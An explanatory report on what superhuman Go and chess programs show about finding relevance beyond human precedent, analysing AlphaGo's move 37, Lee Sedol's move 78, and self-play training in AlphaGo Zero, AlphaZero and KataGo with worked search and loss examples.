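# Superhuman Go and chess play as evidence about relevance beyond human precedent

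## The question and the terms it needs

Superhuman play in Go and chess is play by a computer program that is stronger than any human. A chess program first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997, and a Go program beat one of the top professionals in 2016. Both games have been recorded and taught for centuries, and in both the strongest programs have made moves that human teachers advised against or never considered. Philosophers, AI researchers and players disagree about how much such moves prove.

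The dispute usually starts from a case in which a program plays a move that the watching experts take for a mistake. The move turns out to help later in the game, and the program wins. The experts study the game, and within a few years they play similar moves themselves. Something close to this happened in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, played the South Korean professional Lee Sedol. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. Plaat (2026) notes in *Learning to Play* that Go players now take ideas from AlphaGo's games.

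On one reading, the program found what mattered in the position without a human pointing it out. On another, people had long ago decided what counts as winning when they wrote the rules, so the program only met their standard very efficiently.

### Relevance and the frame problem

In this report, a feature, option or consideration in a situation is relevant if it bears on what should be done. An empty square behind a chess king is relevant if the king may soon have to flee there, and hardly relevant if no attack is coming. Relevance depends on a goal. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) treats the relevance of a feature to a living thing as depending on that living thing's goals and on how the situation promotes or impedes them.

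The frame problem, in the broad sense philosophers give the term, is how an agent finds what is relevant without checking everything. The name comes from a narrower puzzle of 1969, about how to describe in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Logicians have more or less solved that puzzle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, which illustrates the broad problem with a robot that takes a tea-cup from a cupboard. This changes the location of the cup and of a spoon resting in it, but not the room temperature, the date or the colour of the tea-pot. A robot with anything like a human stock of beliefs cannot go through them all each time it moves its arm. Telling it to consider only the relevant ones assumes it can already identify them, and which ones are relevant changes with the task. If the robot is making tea,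 it matters that the pot can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is bare. The story that opens the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* describes a robot that does try to sort the relevant from the irrelevant. It sits outside a room with a time bomb in it, adding irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off. People handle relevance better, and can make a midnight sandwich without stopping to consider that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives.

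Board games pose only part of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a standard complaint against early AI, that its successes came in narrow domains such as chess, where the set of potentially relevant facts is fixed and known in advance. Such a domain is often called a small world, meaning that all the options and outcomes are fixed from the start, as they are not in a large world such as a kitchen. But even a small world can be too big for any computer to check completely. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives rough figures of 35 legal moves per turn and 80 turns per game for chess, and 250 moves and 150 turns for Go. A program therefore has to pick out a few continuations and neglect the rest. The disagreement is partly over whether picking well from a closed list is the same achievement as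 noticing something relevant that was not on any list.

### Goal, features and stakes

The quarrel over superhuman play runs together three questions, which need separate answers.

In Go and chess, people supplied the program's goal. Each game has a win condition, the rule that determines which final positions are won, drawn or lost, and programmers give it to the program. For AlphaGo's self-play training, Silver and colleagues set a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and zero for every move before the end of the game.

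The win condition applies only to finished games, so a player at move 30 cannot use it to tell whether a stone on the left matters more than a stone on the right. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), David Wu, who wrote the Go program KataGo, explains that a program that learns from the final result alone can only guess which aspect of the position lost it the game. Human players spent centuries making similar guesses about which features help to win. They left behind human precedent, which is the moves, plans and maxims found in recorded human play and teaching. A program can absorb precedent by training on human games, or its makers can withhold all precedent and give it only the rules. The rules are also a human product, but they are not precedent in this sense because they settle what is legal and what wins without giving advice about how to play.

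Stakes are what an agent itself stands to gain or lose, as opposed to a score that someone assigns to it. Lee Sedol earned $170,000 from his match against AlphaGo and had a reputation to lose, while AlphaGo was assigned +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Jaeger and colleagues hold that real motivation can come only from precariousness, the condition of a living thing that must keep itself going or die. Someone who agrees may say that a program's moves have only borrowed significance, meaning importance that a system's outputs have only because people supplied the goal or standard they serve. The sum on a pocket calculator, for example, matters because somebody needed the total.

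Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A child learning Go gets the goal of the game from her teacher, yet she may later discover a corner sequence that nobody knew. Or she may care desperately about winning and never discover anything new about the game.

### What a newcomer needs to know about Go and chess

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones do not move once placed, but a player who fills every empty point next to an enemy stone, or next to a connected group of them, captures and removes it. Under the scoring that Wu describes, players get one point for each intersection they occupy or surround at the end, and the second player typically gets another 7.5 points as compensation. The player with the higher total wins, regardless of the margin.

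Territory is the empty points a player surrounds. It takes the fewest stones to make in a corner, where two edges of the board already serve as walls, and the most in the centre, hence the old maxim "corner, side, centre". Stones have influence when they can help a player fight or enclose territory elsewhere later, even if they have not yet enclosed any themselves. Players count lines inward from the edge. A stone on the third line is close enough to the edge to secure territory along the side, while a stone on the fourth line gives up some of that security for influence toward the centre. Players are traditionally taught that this is a fair exchange and that most early stones belong on one of these two lines. A joseki is a standard corner sequence that players accept as fair to both sides, often because one side gets the corner and the other gets influence outside it.

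In Go, a distant stone can be relevant to a local fight. In a ladder, one player chases a few stones diagonally across the board. A single stone in their path near the opposite corner can decide whether the chase succeeds, and a beginner who looks only at the fight will miss that stone.

Human precedent in Go was already changing before computers played the game. In Japan in the 1930s, Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen led a move away from the traditional order of "corner, side, centre" and tried openings that aimed at the middle of the board, including a first move on the centre point. Later players kept some of these ideas and dropped others. A departure from precedent therefore does not by itself show anything beyond human reach, though the recent changes have gone further. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), July 2026) describes professionals who spend hours a day with Go programs,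 and old joseki that hardly anyone plays now.

Chess ends in checkmate, an attack on the king that the king's side cannot answer, or in a draw. Most positions are nowhere near either, and players judge them by features that experience has taught them to look for. Material is the total value of a side's pieces, conventionally one for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. King safety is how well pawns and pieces shelter the king. Piece activity is how much the pieces can usefully do from where they stand, which depends largely on how many good squares they can reach. A sacrifice gives up material for king safety, piece activity or a direct attack. None of these features is part of the win condition. They are human summaries of what tends to lead to checkmate, so a player who weighs them differently departs from precedent without breaking the rules.

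### How the programs choose a move

Chess programs have long looked ahead and scored the positions they reach, a design that Plaat traces to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. In older programs, people wrote the scoring rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) write in *AlphaZero* that traditional chess engines relied on thousands of rules and heuristics handcrafted by strong human players. Stockfish, long the leading engine of this type, combined scores for king safety, mobility, material and other features into an overall figure. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero has no such list of features. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* explains that the program's neural network outputs a value between −1 (certain defeat) and +1 (certain victory), with no explicit intermediate steps in the calculation.

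A neural network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are set by training on examples. The newer programs use networks for two jobs. A policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. That probability, before any look-ahead, is the move's prior. A value network takes a position and estimates the final result, so the program can judge who is ahead without playing every line to the end. AlphaGo used a separate network for each job, while its successors used one network for both.

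Tree search is how the program looks ahead. It tries continuations one after another, favouring moves that have scored well so far and moves with a high prior that it has tried little. After each trial, it updates the scores of the moves that led there. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

In self-play, the program learns from games against versions of itself. Training adjusts the network to better predict the eventual winner and the moves the search selected. The improved network makes the search stronger, so the next games are better to learn from. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a program that began this cycle with completely random moves.

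The prior has a large influence on which moves the search tries, and it can be wrong. A good move with a tiny prior may get so few trials that the program never learns it is good. Wu addresses this in two ways. KataGo's training adds random noise to the priors of the current position, as AlphaZero's did, so that unlikely moves are sometimes tried. It also forces a minimum number of further trials on any move that has had one, because a good move's first evaluation can be poor. Most of these unlikely moves are bad, so Wu removes the forced trials from the training record unless the search found the move worth playing. Departures from habit in these programs therefore begin as random trials, and the search keeps the few that score well.

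### The systems in order

- 1997: Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in New York. It worked by search and a hand-built evaluation.
- October 2015 to May 2017: AlphaGo, whose policy network had first learned to predict the moves of human experts, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. A later version defeated Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in China in 2017.
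- October 2017: DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by self-play alone. The abstract of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) rules out human data, guidance or any knowledge of the domain beyond the rules. After three days of training it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.
- December 2017: AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In the full evaluation that Silver and colleagues presented a year later, it won 155 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest of a thousand.
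- February 2019: Wu released the first account of KataGo, an open-source Go program that also starts from random play. It passed the strength of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of DeepMind's work, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. It is less pure than AlphaZero, since Wu gave it some Go-specific inputs and trained it to predict the final score and the owner of each point as well as the winner.
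- July 2026: Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game to KataGo in Seoul and won the next two, as the Korean daily Segye Ilbo reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026). He had a two-stone handicap, a head start that neither Lee nor Ke received. 羊城晚报 describes the match as a test of how far a human can get when the program gives stones, and nobody proposed that he play it even.

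## The case of move 37

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played the second game of their match in Seoul on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo had won the first game the day before and played Black in the second. Move 37, which AlphaGo played, became the best-known example of a machine departing from human precedent.

### The position and the move

By move 36, Lee had stones in the lower right corner and others higher up the right side. He had just placed a stone between them, on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo had stones along the bottom and in the upper right corner. At move 37 it played on the fifth line, diagonally next to Lee's newest stone, on the side facing the centre.

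Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses an opponent's stone toward the edge, so that the opponent gets territory along the side while the attacker builds a wall facing the centre. The usual target is a stone on the third line. If the opponent then crawls along that line, each step encloses two empty points, one on the first line and one on the second. By the usual maxim, this territory is a fair exchange for influence from the fourth line. Against a stone on the fourth line, the attacker plays on the fifth, and the opponent can enclose three points per step. Teachers considered this a bad trade because the attacker gives up more territory for a wall that is one line further from anything it might enclose.

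AlphaGo had already departed from custom twice before move 37. In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, written on the day of the game, Go program developer Kierulf (2016) points to move 13, which AlphaGo played at the top when professionals would have extended along the bottom. At move 15, it made a peep, a threat to cut two enemy stones apart, which players normally save for much later. It added the missing stone at the bottom only at move 29. In Kierulf's reading, the shoulder hit made these moves work together, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory at the bottom. If he is right, the value of move 37 came partly from stones AlphaGo had placed more than twenty moves earlier in another part of the board, and judging the move only by the exchange on the right side would miss that part of its value.

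### What the players made of it

Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board, then took it off because he assumed someone had passed on the wrong position. Another professional, An Younggil, called the move a rare and intriguing shoulder hit but praised Lee's answer more highly. *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread from the time, contains a second-hand report that one of AlphaGo's moves, apparently this one, made the Chinese champion Gu Li and his colleagues laugh. Six months later, Gu was one of three professionals who wrote DeepMind's official commentaries on the match. The commentaries include assessments AlphaGo made during the games, according to American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016).

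Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before he replied. He pushed out toward the centre alongside the new stone, AlphaGo extended, and the game went on for another 172 moves until Lee resigned. Dean quotes him as saying afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." She also quotes a DeepMind engineer who said that to the team AlphaGo was "really a very, very simple program", and she basically agrees. The two remarks are compatible because Lee was talking about the move and the engineer was talking about the method that produced it.

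Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo five months before it played Lee, later said that move 37 "goes against all conventional teaching" and that no experienced human would have played it, according to Google Arts & Culture. He attributed this to AlphaGo learning the game for itself, so that tradition, theory and human teaching do not influence its decisions. That description fits the later AlphaGo Zero, but it is only half true of the program that played Lee, whose search relied on a network trained on human moves to select which moves to examine.

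### Where "1 in 10,000" comes from

Nearly every account of the move includes the estimate that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. Google, DeepMind's owner, announced this figure after the match, citing its own data. Dean traces it to the policy network that DeepMind had trained to imitate human players. The figure therefore does not measure how good the move was or how likely AlphaGo was to play it.

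It is less obvious whether the same number was also the prior for the move in AlphaGo's search. DeepMind had two policy networks, one trained to predict human moves and the other a copy of it improved through self-play. The self-play network won more than 80% of games between the two, yet Silver and colleagues took the priors from the network trained on human moves because the whole program played better that way. A search needs varied candidates, and they suggest that humans spread their choices over several promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one.

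Their paper describes the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015. DeepMind did not describe the version that beat Lee until 2017, in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, which calls it similar in most regards and lists the main changes. The networks were larger and trained for longer, the hardware was faster, and the value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself with search, rather than from games played by the self-play policy network alone. The list mentions no change in the source of the priors. So in Seoul, the network that predicted human moves very probably produced the 1 in 10,000 estimate and also set the move's initial weight in the search.

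However, the two numbers may have differed. Before using the network's probabilities, the 2015 program adjusted them with a temperature, a setting that makes a set of probabilities more even or more uneven. The temperature was 0.67. Silver and colleagues write it as an exponent, which would turn a probability of 0.0001 into roughly 0.002 before the program rescales all the priors to add up to one. Programmers more often divide by the temperature, and in that case the same setting would shrink the prior to about one in a million. Google's wording, "being played by a human", suggests that it published the unadjusted figure.

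"Human" here refers to players on KGS, an internet Go server. The training data consisted of 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the top ranks on the server. The players were strong but mostly amateurs, and more than a third of the games had a handicap. The network was therefore trained to predict the moves of these players, not those of a world-class professional with two hours on the clock.

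Moves with such a low rating are also more common than they sound. Suppose that in a typical position 100 of the 250 legal moves each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Together they have a 1 in 100 chance, so in a game of 150 moves people would play one or two of them on average. Most would probably be slips or eccentricities. Move 37 was unusual because the program chose it despite giving it a very low prior, and because it was a good move.

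### How the search can choose an unlikely move

On each trial of its tree search, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest score at every position until it stops to estimate who is winning. It calculates the score like this:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average result of the trials that have gone through the move so far. It runs from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win), so a Q of 0 means an even game and a Q of 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning. P is the move's prior. "Total visits" is the number of trials that have passed through the position, and "visits to this move" is the number that chose this move. The constant c determines how much the program explores, and Silver and colleagues set it to 5 for the match against Fan Hui. Everything after Q is a bonus for moves that the program has not yet examined much. The bonus is larger for moves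 with a high prior, grows slowly as total visits rise, and shrinks each time the program tries the move.

Google's statement omits how many trials move 37 received, so the numbers in this example are invented. With c = 5 and 100,000 visits to the position, an untried move with a prior of 0.0001 gets a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × 316, or about 0.158. The favourite has a prior of 0.3 and 60,000 visits, and its bonus has fallen to about 0.008. The untried move's bonus is now about 20 times larger, although its prior is 3,000 times smaller.

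Whether that is enough for the program to try the neglected move depends on how well the favourite is doing. AlphaGo Zero gave untried moves a Q of 0, and if the Lee version did the same, the neglected move's score is 0.158. It overtakes the favourite if the favourite's Q is below 0.15, which corresponds to a 57.5% chance of winning. If the favourite keeps receiving 60% of the trials, the program first tries the neglected move after about 5,000 trials when the position is even, about 50,000 when the favourite has a 55% chance of winning, and about 170,000 when it has a 60% chance. The program therefore tries unlikely moves sooner when the likely ones look worse.

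After the first visit, the bonus halves to about 0.079. After 99 visits it is less than 0.002, and from then on the search depends almost entirely on the move's average result, Q. If its Q stays above the favourite's, the program sends nearly every new trial through it. But AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, so a move that starts gaining visits late may have the higher Q and still not be played. The match version searched for longer when the most visited move and the move with the highest Q were different, giving such a move more time to catch up.

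AlphaGo took half of each trial's estimate from the value network and half from a quick simulated game, scored +1 or −1 depending on who won. In a balanced position, the first trial of a move could therefore return about +0.5 or −0.5, mostly by chance. If it returned +0.5, the program would try the move again at once, and the average would soon settle. After a −0.5, in the illustration above, the program would not return to the move until the position had received nearly seven million trials. A larger prior greatly shortens this delay and also makes the first trial happen sooner. If the adjusted prior for move 37 was 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the program would have tried the move within the first 2,000 trials instead of after about 100,000.

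This also shows that human precedent affected how soon the program examined the move and how much evidence the move needed at first, before later estimates outweighed it. Human play also influenced those estimates, since the quick simulated games used a simple policy that DeepMind had trained on human moves. The value network is the more likely source of a high rating for such an odd move. In the training games that Silver and colleagues built for the 2015 version, the network that predicted human moves played the opening, the program then made one legal move at random, and the self-play network finished the game. The value network learned from the position right after the random move and the result of the game, so it had seen millions of positions that followed moves no sensible player would choose. DeepMind changed the procedure for the Lee version and has described the new one only briefly,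 so it is not certain that the training still included the random move.

### How good the move was

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) checked the move with KataGo, a Go program much stronger than the 2016 version of AlphaGo. It found that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. More recent KataGo networks give the move a prior of about 25% before any search, which is 2,500 times the probability that AlphaGo's imitation of human players gave it. The move was an obvious candidate for KataGo, which had started without any human precedent.

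The move looks less dramatic in the same analysis. KataGo's estimate of who is winning barely changes at move 37 or in the next few moves. KataGo rates some other moves as about as good as move 37, and Lee's reply as the best available.

An ideal estimate already assumes that both sides will play their best moves, so a perfect move leaves it unchanged and any other move lowers it. A move can raise an estimate only if the estimate was wrong before. KataGo's steady estimate is therefore consistent with a very good move, although it is sometimes mistaken for a sign that the move did nothing. The main limitation of the example is that other moves were nearly as good, so AlphaGo could have ignored the fifth line altogether and done about as well.

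The move did not decide the game. Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead, and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from about the middle of the game, while the professional commentators could not tell who was leading. According to the forum thread, Myungwan Kim, a professional commentating for American viewers, found no mistakes by Lee except perhaps one fight that he failed to start at the top of the board. An Younggil thought the lead had changed several times, and the AlphaGo moves he called brilliant were 151, 157 and 159. If the experts could not say where Lee lost, they had little basis for attributing his loss to the one move that had startled them.

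Their surprise was a poor guide to which moves contained something new. Later in the game, AlphaGo's move 167 looked like a blunder that gave Lee a chance to fight back. AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin, so it will choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Human players judge their safety by their lead in points, so a move that gives points away looks wrong to them. Move 167 was probably surprising because the program followed the win condition more literally than people do, not because it contained a new strategic idea.

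### Whether the move was beyond human reach

Even if move 37 was good, it may not have been as alien as its reputation suggests. The shoulder hit is a standard technique, and AlphaGo used it one line further from the edge than usual. Strong professionals also break rules that they teach to beginners. Years earlier, Lee had won a well-known game by playing out a ladder that did not work. Any teacher would call this a beginner's mistake, but the stones he lost helped him elsewhere on the board. Top professionals' moves often puzzle strong amateurs too, and nobody concludes from this that professionals are a different kind of player.

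Google credits AlphaGo with finding solutions that humans "either have been trained not to play or would not consider". Move 37 belongs mainly to the first group. Any professional could have seen that the point was empty and that a stone there would be a shoulder hit. But professionals had learned that such a stone gives away too much on the side, so they could dismiss the move without working it out. Relying on precedent this way saves a great deal of effort, but when a maxim is slightly wrong, nobody does the analysis that would reveal the error. The world champion Zhou Ruiyang told Google DeepMind (2017) that after AlphaGo "no move is impossible to play anymore", which suggests that the barrier had been habit.

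The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) argues that AlphaGo was not bound to find the move. Chance affected its training at many points, including which human positions the network saw and in what order, and which earlier version of itself it played against. The post reasons that the move's high value must have come from self-play, because the parts of the program that imitated humans would have rated it low. If self-play had by chance never explored moves like this one, a second AlphaGo trained in the same way might have passed it over. Even the same trained program might have chosen differently on another day, since the quick simulated games are random. The illustration above supports this last point, because one unlucky simulated game could have turned the search away from the move for the rest of Lee's wait.

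The argument is right about any single training run, but it is weaker when a second program picks the same move. KataGo, which was written by other people and trained on its own games, picked the same point on the board. A quirk of one training run would be unlikely to turn up in another program. The two results are not completely independent, because KataGo uses DeepMind's general method and could share some of its blind spots. Still, the agreement makes it likely that the move's value comes from the game of Go and not from an accident of AlphaGo's training.

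### Lee's move 78

Three days after the second game, Lee played a move that, like move 37, Google gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. He had lost the first three games and with them the match. In the fourth he played White, took territory at the edges, and then invaded the large area that AlphaGo was building in the centre and at the top. By move 77, the commentators had begun to think his position was lost. At move 78, he wedged a stone between two black ones in the middle of the board. Gu Li called it a divine move and said he had not foreseen it at all.

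AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was poor, but it estimated its chance of winning at 70%. That estimate did not collapse until move 87. AlphaGo then made a series of very bad moves until about move 101, and Lee had taken the lead by move 92. AlphaGo resigned after move 180. According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), lead researcher David Silver cancelled the next day's outing so the team could look for a bug, but they did not find one. Team member Ioannis Antonoglou told IT Brew that the bug was Lee's ingenuity. In *Game 5*, his commentary on the final game, Fan writes that Lee's win drew CNN and the BBC to the match and dominated the Korean news for two days.

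The search formula helps to explain why AlphaGo did not anticipate the wedge. To do so, the program would have had to consider it as a possible reply while choosing its own earlier moves, and positions a few moves ahead receive far fewer trials than the current one. Suppose such a position gets 2,000 trials and Lee's most likely reply there gets 1,200 of them, with a prior of 0.3. An untried reply with a prior of 0.0001 then has a bonus of about 0.022, against 0.056 for the favourite. If the position is otherwise even, the search never tries the unlikely reply. AlphaGo's search overcame a low prior at move 37, but a low prior may have kept it from finding the wedge in game four, and the difference may be largely due to how many trials each position received.

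But this can explain only the surprise. After Lee played the move, AlphaGo no longer had to predict it, yet it still misjudged the position for several moves, so its search must also have been missing something in the continuations. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, suspected a known weakness of this kind of search, which can neglect a line that looks unimportant but decides the fight.

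Professionals and newer programs have since rated the wedge lower than the commentators did, mostly concluding that it should not have worked and that Black stays ahead with the right answer at move 79. Lee's move was therefore probably weaker, strictly speaking, than AlphaGo's move 37, though it had a far larger effect on the result. It was an excellent practical choice in a game he was losing, and AlphaGo did not find the right answer.

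Fan took the estimate of 1 in 10,000 for move 37 as evidence that no experienced player would have played it, but Lee played move 78, which had the same estimate. The estimate means that a move is rare in the recorded games of strong players. By itself, it is weak evidence that no person would play the move, because people can find moves they don't usually play.

### A case picked out after the event

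Move 37 was one of 517 moves AlphaGo made in the five games. It became famous because it looked strange to experts and because AlphaGo then won. AlphaGo's moves between 87 and 101 in game four also looked strange, but nobody calls those creative, because it lost that game. If the result decides whether people call a strange move an insight or a malfunction, the strange moves in games the program won will always look like insights. The experts' later praise has a similar weakness, since they already knew the result.

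KataGo's analysis mostly avoids this problem, because its evaluation of the position does not depend on who won in 2016 or on what anyone said about the move. It supports the modest conclusion that, at least once, a program gave a sound move almost no weight based on human play, but examined it anyway and chose it based on its own estimates. The program identified something that mattered in this position and that players had learned from human precedent to overlook.

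People have often drawn much larger conclusions from move 37. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that with this move AlphaGo demonstrated the potential of AI and signalled that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. Later results may prove him right, but the move could not have shown that the techniques were ready. AlphaGo was choosing from a closed list of legal moves, and its estimates were trustworthy only because the rules let it play out millions of games and see who had won. The move is not evidence about problems that lack such a list or clear rules for judging the result. It also doesn't help answer the questions of goal and stakes.

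One move also cannot show how often this happens. To find out, someone would have to run the human-trained network over all 517 moves, list those it rated below a fixed threshold, and have a stronger program judge each one regardless of who won the game. The list would probably include some of the blunders from game four as well as move 37.

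## Training experiments: learning with and without human games

When AlphaGo played move 37, its search still relied on networks first trained on human games. DeepMind then built versions that used less and less human material, until little more than the rules was left. These versions form a rough experiment on what human precedent contributes to strong play. DeepMind's stated motive was that human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable for some problems (Silver and Hassabis, 2017).

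### The versions compared

| Version | Human games in training | Other human help beyond the rules | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, as it beat Fan Hui | Yes, at the start | Hand-designed inputs, quick simulated games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, as it beat Lee Sedol | Yes, at the start | The same | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | The same | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | None | Board symmetry | 5,185 |

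The ratings come from a tournament in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, where each program had five seconds per move. On the Elo scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. It shared AlphaGo Zero's network design and training method, but its training started from human games, so it is the most useful comparison in the table.

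AlphaGo Zero was given slightly more than the rules of Go. Its network had the same grid layout as the board, and its training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change the position's value. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry. Both programs had a perfect simulator of the rules, so their look-ahead always computed the correct position after each move.

Go programmers had long taken for granted that a program should not fill in its own eyes. An eye is an empty point that a group of stones surrounds, and a player who fills in their own eyes can lose the whole group. Earlier programs ruled out such moves in advance. DeepMind removed this restriction from AlphaGo Zero, which had to learn that the moves were bad.

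### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero's training repeats the following cycle:

1. The network starts with random settings, so its move probabilities and its estimates of the result mean nothing.
2. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 search trials, which take about 0.4 seconds, and records what share of the trials each move received.
3. For the first 30 moves, it picks moves at random in proportion to those shares, so that the games differ. After that it plays the most-tried move.
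4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program labels every position in the game with the result: +1 if the player to move went on to win, −1 if that player lost.
5. Training draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games, 2,048 at a time. It adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's shares and its estimates move closer to the results.
6. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the production of new games.

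The cycle works because the search usually finds better moves than the network does on its own. Early in training, the search can be reliable only near the end of a game, where it reaches finished positions whose result is determined by the rules.

AlphaZero simplified the cycle. It runs 800 trials per move and updates one network continually, without the contest in step 6.

AlphaGo Zero's strength depends heavily on both its network and its search. Without search, the network trained for 40 days had a rating of 3,055, close to that of the whole program that beat Fan Hui. Search added more than 2,000 points. The network has therefore learned much of the judgement about which moves are worth considering, but it is far from superhuman on its own.

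### The loss function

Step 5 works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far the network is from its targets:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the result of the game and v is the network's estimate of it. If the player to move won and the network had estimated 0.2, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If the network had estimated −0.5, it is 2.25.

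The second term compares π(a), the share of the search's trials that went to each legal move a, with p(a), the network's prior probability for that move. Suppose the search gave 60% of its trials to move A, 30% to B and 10% to C, while the network's priors were 10%, 60% and 30%. The term is then about 1.66. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.90, if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly.

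The last term is the sum of the squares of all the network's adjustable numbers, θ, multiplied by a constant, c, which DeepMind set to 0.0001. This discourages extreme values, which can let a network memorise particular games.

The formula has no term for territory, influence or any other feature that human players use. The win condition enters through z and through the search, which scores any finished position it reaches.

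### How one result becomes a judgement about an early position

If Black wins a game at move 180, the positions at moves 80 and 179 get the same label, although Black may have been losing at move 80 and won only because White blundered at move 150. A single label is therefore very weak evidence about an early position.

The network makes up for this by averaging. The same middle-game position almost never appears twice in training, but the same adjustable numbers produce the estimates for all positions, so each correction also affects positions that the network treats as similar. Suppose Black has a wall facing an open side in 1,000 training positions and wins 600 of those games. If the network cannot tell the positions apart, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. Late blunders by either side add noise, but their effects largely cancel out with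 enough games.

Suppose 400 of the walls have a weak point where White can cut through. Black wins 150 of those 400 games and 450 of the other 600. A network that responds to the weak point can estimate −0.25 where it is present and 0.5 where it is absent, which lowers the average squared error from 0.96 to about 0.83. Training therefore pushes the network to respond to the weak point, even though nobody has named it or marked it as important. A feature thus becomes relevant by helping to predict who wins.

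The search then carries the estimate back to earlier moves. If trials from move 60 often reach good positions at move 80, the search gives more trials to the moves that lead there, and the second term of the loss raises their priors. As play improves, late blunders become rarer and the labels on early positions become more reliable. But the network learns who wins between players of its current strength, so a position that is good for one generation of the program can be bad for a later one.

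*ELF OpenGo* (2019), Facebook's account of its replication, reports that the program learned good middle-game and endgame moves at almost the same rate, although one might expect it to master endgames first and work backwards. The similar rates fit the labelling method, which attaches the result to every position at once instead of passing it back one move at a time.

The method can also fail, as it did when Silver and colleagues trained the first AlphaGo's value network on complete human games. The network memorised results because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on training games and 0.37 on new ones. They fixed this by training on 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. The network needed results from a huge number of separate games to learn which features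 mattered, and the human record was too small to supply them at one position per game.

### What the match results show

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. It then won a match against that version 100–0, using four of Google's specialised processors while the older version used 48.

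The 100–0 score is poor evidence about the effect of training on human games, because DeepMind had also changed the network. To measure that change's effect, DeepMind trained four network designs on the same self-play data. A newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. A 1,200-point lead corresponds to winning about 999 games in 1,000, so the new design alone could explain the score.

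The match against AlphaGo Master is more informative. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million of its own games, beat Master 89–11. Starting from human games had evidently given Master no lasting advantage. It is less clear whether starting from them did harm, since Master also kept the hand-designed inputs and simulated games, and the match compared only one trained program of each kind.

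AlphaZero extended the result to chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 44 million self-play games in chess, 24 million in shogi and 21 million in Go. The chess training took nine hours, with 5,000 processors generating the games. A single processor would have needed about five years to generate them.

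In an early match of 100 games at one minute per move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws. In a later match of 1,000 games, where each side had three hours plus 15 seconds per move, it won 155 and lost six. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero also beat a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong library of opening moves. In shogi it won 91.2% of its games against the program Elmo, and in Go it won 61% against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Separate training runs reached similar strength, so the result was not due to luck in a single run.

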